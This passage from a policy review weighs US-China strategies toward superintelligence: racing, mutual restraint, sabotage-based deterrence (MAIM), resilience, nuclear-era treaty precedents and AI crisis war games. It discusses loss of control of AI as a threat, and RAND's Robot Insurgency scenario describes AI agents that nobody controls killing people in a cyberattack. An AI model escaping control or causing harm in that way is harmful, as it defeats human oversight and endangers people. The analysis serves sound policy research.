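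Good security does not solve the problem. It can stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the project's work, but that gives them more reason to attack, and a project concentrated in one guarded place is an easier target.

Two nuclear powers might still avoid war, as they did in the Cold War, but winning the AI race would create a problem at home, because whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably defeat domestic opposition too. Aschenbrenner hopes that American checks and balances would hold. Katzke and Futerman doubt they would, because a race would make the project fast and secret, with little room for public oversight.

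Aschenbrenner's safety argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to stop and work on alignment, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a project that will continue whatever the result. Speed also reduces the amount of research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

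This only partly answers the claim that safety research needs advanced systems, because a halt at a low level of capability could leave researchers without the systems they most need to study. It supports moving slowly through each level of capability more than stopping early. But even fully solving alignment would not prevent misuse, a preventive war, or a gradual transfer of power to machines that do exactly what their owners ask.

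How much risk is acceptable depends partly on values. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red. The physicist Arthur Compton set a far stricter limit for the first atomic test, accepting at most a three-in-a-million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that leaders may favour their own citizens, but only when choosing among strategies that respect a limit on catastrophic and irreversible risk to anyone.

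The numbers in Katzke and Futerman's example are also open to question. The project's 10 per cent risk covers only loss of control. If the project also had a 15 per cent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, and the two risks were independent, its total risk would be 23.5 per cent, higher than the 20 per cent risk from holding back. An agreement might also make China less likely to build superintelligence. If it cut that chance to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer even without counting the risk of war.

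### Holding back together

Katzke and Futerman describe the result as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game in the RAND model. In their example, a country gets 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could support an agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

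These payoffs reflect the view that winning a race is hardly better than losing it. Aschenbrenner would give racing alone a much higher value. If that value were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not be enough to sustain an agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that certainty unrealistic. In 2025 researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, many frontier models were open-weight, and governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems.

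In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall distinguishes the race with China for economic and military supremacy from the race to superintelligence. He wants the United States to dominate the first "without triggering disaster in the second". An agreement limited to superintelligence would therefore let both countries keep competing in most uses of AI.

Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also be easier to check, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would stand out from ordinary AI work. They acknowledge that smaller or scattered projects would be harder to spot. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, are more pessimistic about checking AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would have to see many economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading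 states and companies form a cartel whose rules make military systems recognisable.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that states put survival first, but their argument relies on threats instead of trust. Suppose country B learns that country A is close to superintelligence. If A loses control of it, B may be destroyed along with everyone else. If A keeps control, B is at A's mercy. Either way, B has a reason to disable the project, and if A understands this, A has little reason to start it.

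Deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on AI projects being easier to disrupt than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting the largest data centres underground could make them take three to five times as long to build and raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. Underground data centres would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A threatened state can begin with espionage and covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks would usually be unnecessary.

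For the threat to work, five conditions have to hold:

| Condition | How Hendrycks and colleagues would meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear red lines | States distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services |
| Visibility | Espionage, then inspections that states accept in order to avoid an attack |
| Ability to act | Stronger cyber capabilities, and an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres |
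| Will to act | Fear for national survival, with each side's readiness to act known in advance |
| Controlled escalation | A known sequence of responses, and data centres far from cities |

### The time available to stop a project

States also have to act quickly enough. The timing condition is

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the start of the forbidden work until a rival has convincing evidence of it. Decision time is how long leaders take to choose a response, and action time is how long the response takes to stop the work. The numbers of months in this table are invented:

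| Situation | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Breakout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | Stopped with three months to spare |
| Faster AI research | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Completed a month too early to stop |
| Better secrecy | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | Completed a month too early to stop |
| Faster research, response chosen in advance | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | Stopped with two weeks to spare |

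Breakout could take much less than five months. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of AI research speeding up tenfold once AI systems carry out all of it. Nine months of work would then take less than one month, and leaders would hardly have time to meet. States would need to draw the red line before a project automated its research, but at that stage the project would look much like any other.

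Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 large data centres host a forbidden project. After three months, an intelligence agency has identified nine of the 10 but also suspects nine innocent sites, so half its targets are wrong. After another three months, it has cleared eight of the innocent sites, and nine of its ten remaining targets are right. But with the extra wait, the whole response takes nine months, which is too long even in the starting case.

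Choosing a response in advance saves time but leaves leaders little chance to notice a mistake. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr also argues that a country escapes the threat if it can reach superintelligence before an attack arrives. When the timing is close, MAIM could therefore encourage the race it is meant to prevent.

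### Doubts about the threat

Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another's data centres. They cite two 2025 papers in support, a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash and *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. Rendall and colleagues list David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, written for MIRI, among the differing views on this. *Refining MAIM* is an attempt to find changes that would help MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence.

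The United States accepted a danger of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. By then, though, it might be too late to meet the timing condition.

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that hitting them all is unnecessary, because cyberattacks can disrupt a project and a state can also threaten targets unrelated to AI. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to cause severe, well-targeted damage, including in wartime.

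Covert sabotage that avoids starting a war may also fail to discourage the next project. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, and a victim that blames bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the beginning of the war there, according to the retired US Air Force general David Deptula in Fortune (2026). This makes it more believable that governments see data centres as targets, but it is weak evidence about whether one nuclear power would strike another's territory in peacetime.

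Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards. In the Cold War, neither side could win by striking first, because the other would keep enough weapons to retaliate. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that the superpowers also chose to remain vulnerable by limiting their missile defences in a 1972 treaty. Both descriptions are accurate, but a nuclear power could wait until its enemy attacked and still retaliate, whereas a state that waits for its rival to finish a superintelligence may have no useful response left.

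Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary, because dangerous projects would eventually need fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would still consider it, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent. The delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it could also encourage each side to build AI systems designed to overpower the other. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

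### Protection that hides too much

Deterrence by sabotage needs security that stops terrorists but not foreign governments. Many precautions, such as vetting staff and restricting access to information, hinder both, so they also make it harder for a rival government to monitor the project. In the table above, better secrecy raised detection time from three months to seven, and deterrence failed even though the speed of AI research stayed the same.

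Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert interference and cyberattacks stopped working, the rival would have only the threat of missiles left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a secret project was inside. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe, and the other's reaction leaves both worse off.

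Inspections could show rivals what espionage no longer revealed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry them out and report only whether a site was following the rules, whereas a human inspector could remember or leak whatever else they saw. This might let a state protect its project strongly against theft without hiding it from rivals. But two states that were threatening each other would have to agree on the rules, the equipment and the sites, when MAIM's supposed advantage is that it works without long treaty negotiations.

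The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further, with a plan that makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately creates "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Publishing the research makes rival projects easier to understand, but it also gives everyone the methods needed for a breakout, so preventing one depends more on the threat to destroy their chips.

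### Withstanding a rival's breakthrough

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout Strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, is meant to make a breakthrough less frightening. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or limit the pace of AI progress.

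Suppose American leaders see a 30 per cent chance that a rival with a six-month lead could dominate the United States. A crash programme would remove this danger but carry a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, which they consider equally bad. They would choose the crash programme. If better defences cut the risk of domination to 10 per cent, they would do better to keep working carefully.

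Defences would also make an attack on American AI projects less tempting. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller lists three ways to prevent such attacks: making them likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better, such as a technology-sharing agreement. Retaliation is difficult if nobody can tell who carried out a covert attack, which strengthens the case for resilience. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Fear of a disarming attack could start a war even if no such attack were possible, so defences need to be convincing as well as effective.

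Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks and accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes resilience central to a competitive national strategy.

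Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing and new products would still need factories, so no country would suddenly become helpless. If this is wrong, resilience is much less useful, because backup power and better cybersecurity might achieve little against a rival whose AI had compressed decades of weapons research into a year. But they would still help in many less extreme situations, including terrorist attacks and accidents.

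Resilience offers less protection against loss of control. In the example above, the United States no longer needs a crash programme, but its rival might still run one, and a 15 per cent chance of disaster would threaten both countries. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not restrict such projects, so a planner who thinks alignment is hard would also need an agreement or a credible threat.

Resilience would be difficult to combine with MAIM, though. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. A rival could reasonably suspect that a hidden, well-protected data centre was meant for racing without interruption. Mazarr also calls for better intelligence, which would be harder to gather if China hid its projects too. Inspections might ease these suspicions, but they would also reveal targets to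 a potential attacker.

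## Historical precedents for AI agreements and state projects

Governments have tried most of these strategies with other technologies. They have negotiated limits on warships and biological weapons, run crash programmes to beat a rival, and sabotaged an enemy's centrifuges. These cases are useful for AI only where the features that decided their outcomes are also present with AI.

### The offer to give up the bomb

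In June 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed to put them under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to a State Department report written largely by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

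Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, made it tougher by removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters, adding swift punishment for violators, and asking for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. The Soviet counter-proposal was just as one-sided. It required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

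Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium for a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

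The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was also a problem. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. An AI halt could fail in the same way. If China had to reveal its data centres before the United States gave up anything, the United States could withdraw and keep a list of targets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty, is less one-sided than Baruch's plan because it gives both countries seats on its governing council, but they would still have to agree on who discloses what first.

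The plan also relied on bad technical forecasts. Oppenheimer's group hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this never became practical. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, David Lilienthal, who helped lead the work, later acknowledged that he and other experts had been wrong about what atomic energy would become. People who write AI treaties today could be equally wrong about which inputs will matter in ten years.

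The episode offers some encouragement to advocates of a halt, because ideas that would normally have sounded naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. But much of that support was shallow, and Baruch's team lost interest once a deal required real concessions. A warning shot in AI might similarly lead governments to briefly consider a halt without making them willing to make the concessions it would require.

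### Limits that states accepted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship takes years to build and has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, so ordinary intelligence work could reveal a serious violation.

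The five powers in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 scrapped ships and mostly kept to its totals, but they began to compete in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed much of that gap. Japan came to resent its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits after 1936. The arrangement therefore ended mainly because Japan no longer wanted it, and everyone could see this coming. A cap on AI training might also shift competition to whatever it left out, such as better algorithms, and China would be unlikely to accept permanent second place.

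The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

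*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the Biological Weapons Convention and four other cases that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. The United States rejected a later proposal for checking compliance with the convention, partly to protect its companies' secrets, and AI companies could raise the same objection. AI research is also like biology in that a forbidden experiment can look like a permitted one. But frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, which makes it easier to find than a fermenter used to make biological weapons.

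The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It limited the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of them. Members report their own figures, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that one banned gas was declining more slowly than it should have been. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

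The Montreal Protocol banned ozone-depleting chemicals even though private companies made them. But those companies could sell substitutes, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to adapt, and cheating gave no country a military advantage. A halt could let AI companies keep selling existing models and specialised systems, but these are poor substitutes for superintelligence if a company's investors are funding it to build that.

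The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was much more intrusive. An exile group had exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002, which led to inspections, sanctions and years of negotiation. Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and accepted low limits on how much it could enrich and store. This lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, other countries lifted economic sanctions.

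Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States withdrew anyway in 2018, because the Trump administration thought the deal too weak and objected that it ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Critics also thought Iran might cheat in secret. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them as American sanctions tightened. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

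The inspections worked, but they could not keep the United States in the agreement. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar weakness. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly disrupt an AI agreement, even if both sides were obeying it.

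### Two crash programmes

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and the Apollo programme about $25 billion, in the dollars of the time. Each took roughly 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. In an economy of $30 trillion, that share would be $120 billion a year, less than the largest American technology companies together invested in 2025. The United States could therefore afford a national AI project on this scale, but the project might not get far ahead by buying the same chips as everyone else.

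Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only on becoming president. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises a study by Toby Ord, who concludes that key ideas would leak from an AI project even with security as tight as at the Los Alamos laboratory. Because rivals would stay close behind, Ord warns developers not to leave safety work until just before they reach powerful AI. The Manhattan Project also supports Katzke and Futerman's worry about oversight, since secrecy kept most of Congress from knowing about it.

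Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had learned from captured documents that the German programme had not progressed far. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, but the United States now wanted a bomb for its war with Japan. The work continued after that war ended too. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

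The United States overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and then underestimated the Soviet Union's, although the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

Apollo was largely public, and it did have a rival. The Soviet government approved its own Moon landing programme in 1964 but denied being in a race, and its giant rocket failed in all four test flights. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested that the two countries go to the Moon together, but no agreement followed. After the first landing in 1969, NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, and its flights to the Moon ended in 1972.

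The Apollo program and the Manhattan Project ended differently because a Moon landing brought prestige, most of which came with the first one, whereas bombs remained useful as long as an enemy might have them. Superintelligence would be more like the bomb, and commercial profits would be a further reason to keep developing it. That makes the Manhattan Project a discouraging precedent for Barnett and Scher's hope of turning a national AI project into a halt on development.

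### Sabotage at Natanz

From about 2007 to 2010, malicious software later named Stuxnet attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel have never officially admitted responsibility, though reporters have traced the operation to them.

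American officials later told reporters that the Stuxnet attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Independent analysts have estimated a much smaller effect, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept growing. By 2013 Iran had installed about twice as many centrifuges as it had when the damage occurred. It also built up its own hacking forces, and American officials blamed it for attacks on US banks and on the Saudi state oil company.

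The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program reportedly began in 2006. If it took four years and delayed Iran by two, sabotage at that rate would slow a project without stopping it. Still, the operation did not start a war, and the delay may have given diplomats time to reach the 2015 nuclear deal.

MAIM requires more than Stuxnet achieved. Stuxnet worked because Iran's engineers did not know at first that they were under attack, but a deterrent has to be known to its target. Iran was also much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. China or the United States could retaliate far more severely, which might discourage an attack or cause the conflict to escalate. Unless the attack destroys the chips, an AI project might also recover faster than an enrichment plant, because developers can restart training from a saved copy.

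### How AI compares

Four features help to explain why some limits held. The entries in this table are rough judgements about the time when states were negotiating.

| Technology | Military value | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Private ownership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Very high | Low without inspectors | One, soon two | Little | No agreement |
| Large warships, 1922 | High | High | Five main naval powers | Some shipyards | Held for about 14 years |
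| Biological weapons, 1972 | Uncertain | Very low | Many | Much of the civilian industry | Huge secret violation |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals, 1987 | Almost none | High | Few producers, many users | Nearly all | Almost complete phase-out |
| Iranian enrichment, 2015 | High | High with inspectors | One country under limits | None | Worked until the US withdrew |
| Frontier AI today | Potentially very high | Medium for large data centres, low for research | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Nearly all | Undecided |

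AI has the kind of military value that doomed the Baruch Plan, and private companies control it, as they did the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The most favorable condition for an agreement is the small number of leading developers, which could grow if the compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling. Large training runs are easier to detect than research, so a limit on them has better precedents than a ban on research.

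In 1922, countries agreed to limit their warships despite the ships' military value, partly because each navy could see that its rivals were also giving something up. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from others. On this view, a lasting AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

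### Does arms control fit AI?

The Perry World House collection reports broad agreement among its contributors that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe base their doubts about inspecting AI on a study of 150 years of weapon technology. They place AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

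Nuclear technology also has military and civilian uses that look alike, but it is confined to a few specialised sites. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept inspections.

American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time, although the two countries were reaching agreements on missiles in the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and the United States would not accept inspections close enough to tell a repair craft from a weapon.

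The history of those missiles gives some hope, though. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched military and civilian rockets from similar pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 over inspections. The superpowers later moved their missiles into underground silos for military and technical reasons and kept space rockets above ground, which made the missiles much easier to count. The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose could deliberately separate military AI from civilian AI in a similar way, for example with distinct hardware or isolated networks.

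The argument applies most strongly to an agreement that bans military AI and allows civilian AI. A halt on all training above a certain size would not require inspectors to tell military from civilian uses, because it would ban such training for any purpose. They would still have to tell training from running existing models, and might see secrets while doing so.

Michael Horowitz, one of the collection's editors, and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that nuclear controls work because a few countries can withhold uranium and plutonium, and that AI has no equivalent. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the need for such chips. They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's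 position, whereas AI becomes useful gradually. They would rather adapt existing bodies, such as aviation and medicines regulators.

These are good objections to a permanent ban on the spread of AI in general, but they are weaker against a limit on the most dangerous systems. This is because Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might bring a sudden and lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven. Standards bodies also work best when members want to comply, and a state that expected to win a race would not want to.

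Baker defends the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which draws on more than 50 years of inspections and over a dozen agreements. According to Hatz's summary, Baker thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Vermeer takes a middle position in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that states can monitor. Dangerous AI that anyone can obtain might need rules closer to those for genetic engineering. A capability could move from the first group to the second as it becomes cheaper.

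Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history, defends the comparison on different grounds. Even if nuclear institutions would not work for AI, Hatz argues, the comparison can supply useful concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals thinkable. That is a reasonable case for studying the history, but it does not make an AI treaty more likely to succeed. The review also left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case closely, so it probably over-represents people who find the comparison useful.

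### What a few famous cases cannot show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear age is a single case and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They cite one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how officials formed beliefs and responded to information. But historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

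Studying only successful agreements can make a feature look decisive even if it is also common among failures. Suppose states made 20 agreements to limit technologies and five lasted, all with strong inspections. If 12 of the 15 failed agreements also had strong inspections, only five of the 17 agreements with them lasted. States may also accept inspections mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case their intentions, rather than the inspections, would explain their compliance.

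Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build computers for AI, is a closer precedent for a state AI project than the Manhattan Project. It began in 1982, and the United States responded with its own programme, which cost about $1 billion. The Japanese project ended without the breakthroughs it had promised, and the feared Japanese lead in AI never appeared. People tend to remember the national projects that succeeded, and advocates of a new Manhattan Project have little reason to mention this one.

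By contrast, the public record may make sabotage look less effective than it is, because an operation that quietly ruined a programme might still be secret. Stuxnet became famous because it spread beyond Natanz and security researchers found it.

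## Crisis exercises and war games

No government has yet had to deal with an AI system spreading out of control, or with a rival weeks away from superintelligence. Historical cases are only partly comparable, so researchers also run exercises in which they describe a crisis to a group, give each person a role and record what the group decides. Barnett and Scher count plans for an AI emergency among their most important topics, and exercises are one of the few ways to test such a plan before anyone needs it.

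### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a situation, and the players discuss it in their roles and choose what to do. The facilitator then decides what happens as a result, and the players respond to the new situation in the next turn. A tabletop exercise is more elaborate than a decision game, in which players spend an hour or two saying how they would respond to a prompt. It takes much less time than a full-scale war game, which can take a year to plan and last more than a week.

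Some facilitators use dice or fixed rules to decide the results of players' actions, while others rely mostly on their own judgement. If a player orders a cyberattack, its success may depend on what the facilitator believes about cyber warfare, so the outcome of an exercise partly reflects the facilitator's beliefs.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* why RAND uses exercises to study AGI. They expect American policy to develop mainly through crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to settle most of the rules beforehand. Officials can still prepare by learning which facts and powers they would want in a crisis, and exercises reveal these when players ask for information or authority they do not have.

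### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running exercise of this kind is Intelligence Rising, which researchers connected with Cambridge and Oxford turned into a structured game in 2019. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

The basic game has four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, in which a team takes up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort between AI capabilities and safety. Teams can keep their choices secret, and all of them commit before learning what the others have done. The facilitator then works out the results, using each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic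 strength.

Research moves up a "technology tree" whose top level is radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. For example, if two teams each had a 70 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance of both being safe would be 49 per cent.

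The games tended to follow a similar course. Companies began racing early, and both governments and companies stole research. American companies then drew closer to Washington, and Chinese companies worked with Beijing almost as a single team. Governments mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI systems had already caused. Global stability, scored out of 10, started at 7 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed Western companies but did not stop AI progress.

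Several teams often reached the top level on the final turn. In "quite a few games", the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader. This matters for MAIM because the risk of an attack had not deterred the leader in those games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how often it did deter a leader, so the games do not show how well deterrence worked overall.

Players agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party broke the agreement. In some games the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Cooperation worked best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strong inspections. It usually also required governments to take control of their companies or form partnerships with them. Negotiations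 in the last minutes of a game rarely satisfied both sides. Players who paused before AGI to check that their systems were safe often avoided a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to. This fits Tan's model, in which a country deploys a dangerous system because it expects its rival to do the same. Teams may also have been less willing to wait because the game was nearly over and they would not learn the outcome if they waited.

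Other results are due more to the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually fell behind. The designers also set AI progress at a faster pace than they expected in reality, though they now think the faster pace was more accurate.

The facilitators also designed the game and wrote up its lessons, and they completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these weaknesses. Their findings are best read as the considered impressions of three experienced people, because words like "often" and "usually" are not based on a count.

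The Chinese team tended to seem steadier than the American one and at least as careful about safety. This is better evidence of how Westerners who follow AI imagine the Chinese government than of how that government would act, because the players were mostly Americans and Europeans. Of the games, 34 took place in Britain, the United States and continental Europe, eight were online and one was in Singapore. The facilitators doubt that a confident portrayal of a government is necessarily accurate. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

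Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war. They now think a good outcome often depends on a prior agreement that whoever builds transformative AI first will leave the other side's system of government alone. With such a guarantee, they would accept a Chinese victory in the race to avoid a catastrophe. They do not know how to stop the winner from breaking its promise, a problem that also weakens proposals to share the benefits of AGI.

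### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

RAND's exercises cover hours or days of a crisis rather than a decade of competition. Each one simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the national security advisor, and 10 to 16 participants play the other members. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the group plays two turns in two hours. Participants need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Note-takers record which judgements the discussion depended on and which capabilities and plans the participants wished they had.

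RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Three of the scenarios bear directly on the questions in the research agendas:

| Scenario | Runs reported | First turn | Second turn | Question it bears on |
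|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support | Whether to race or seek an agreement |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles | The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls | Emergency plans, attribution and contact with Beijing |
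| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | The same crisis continues | Whether defences can keep up with misuse |

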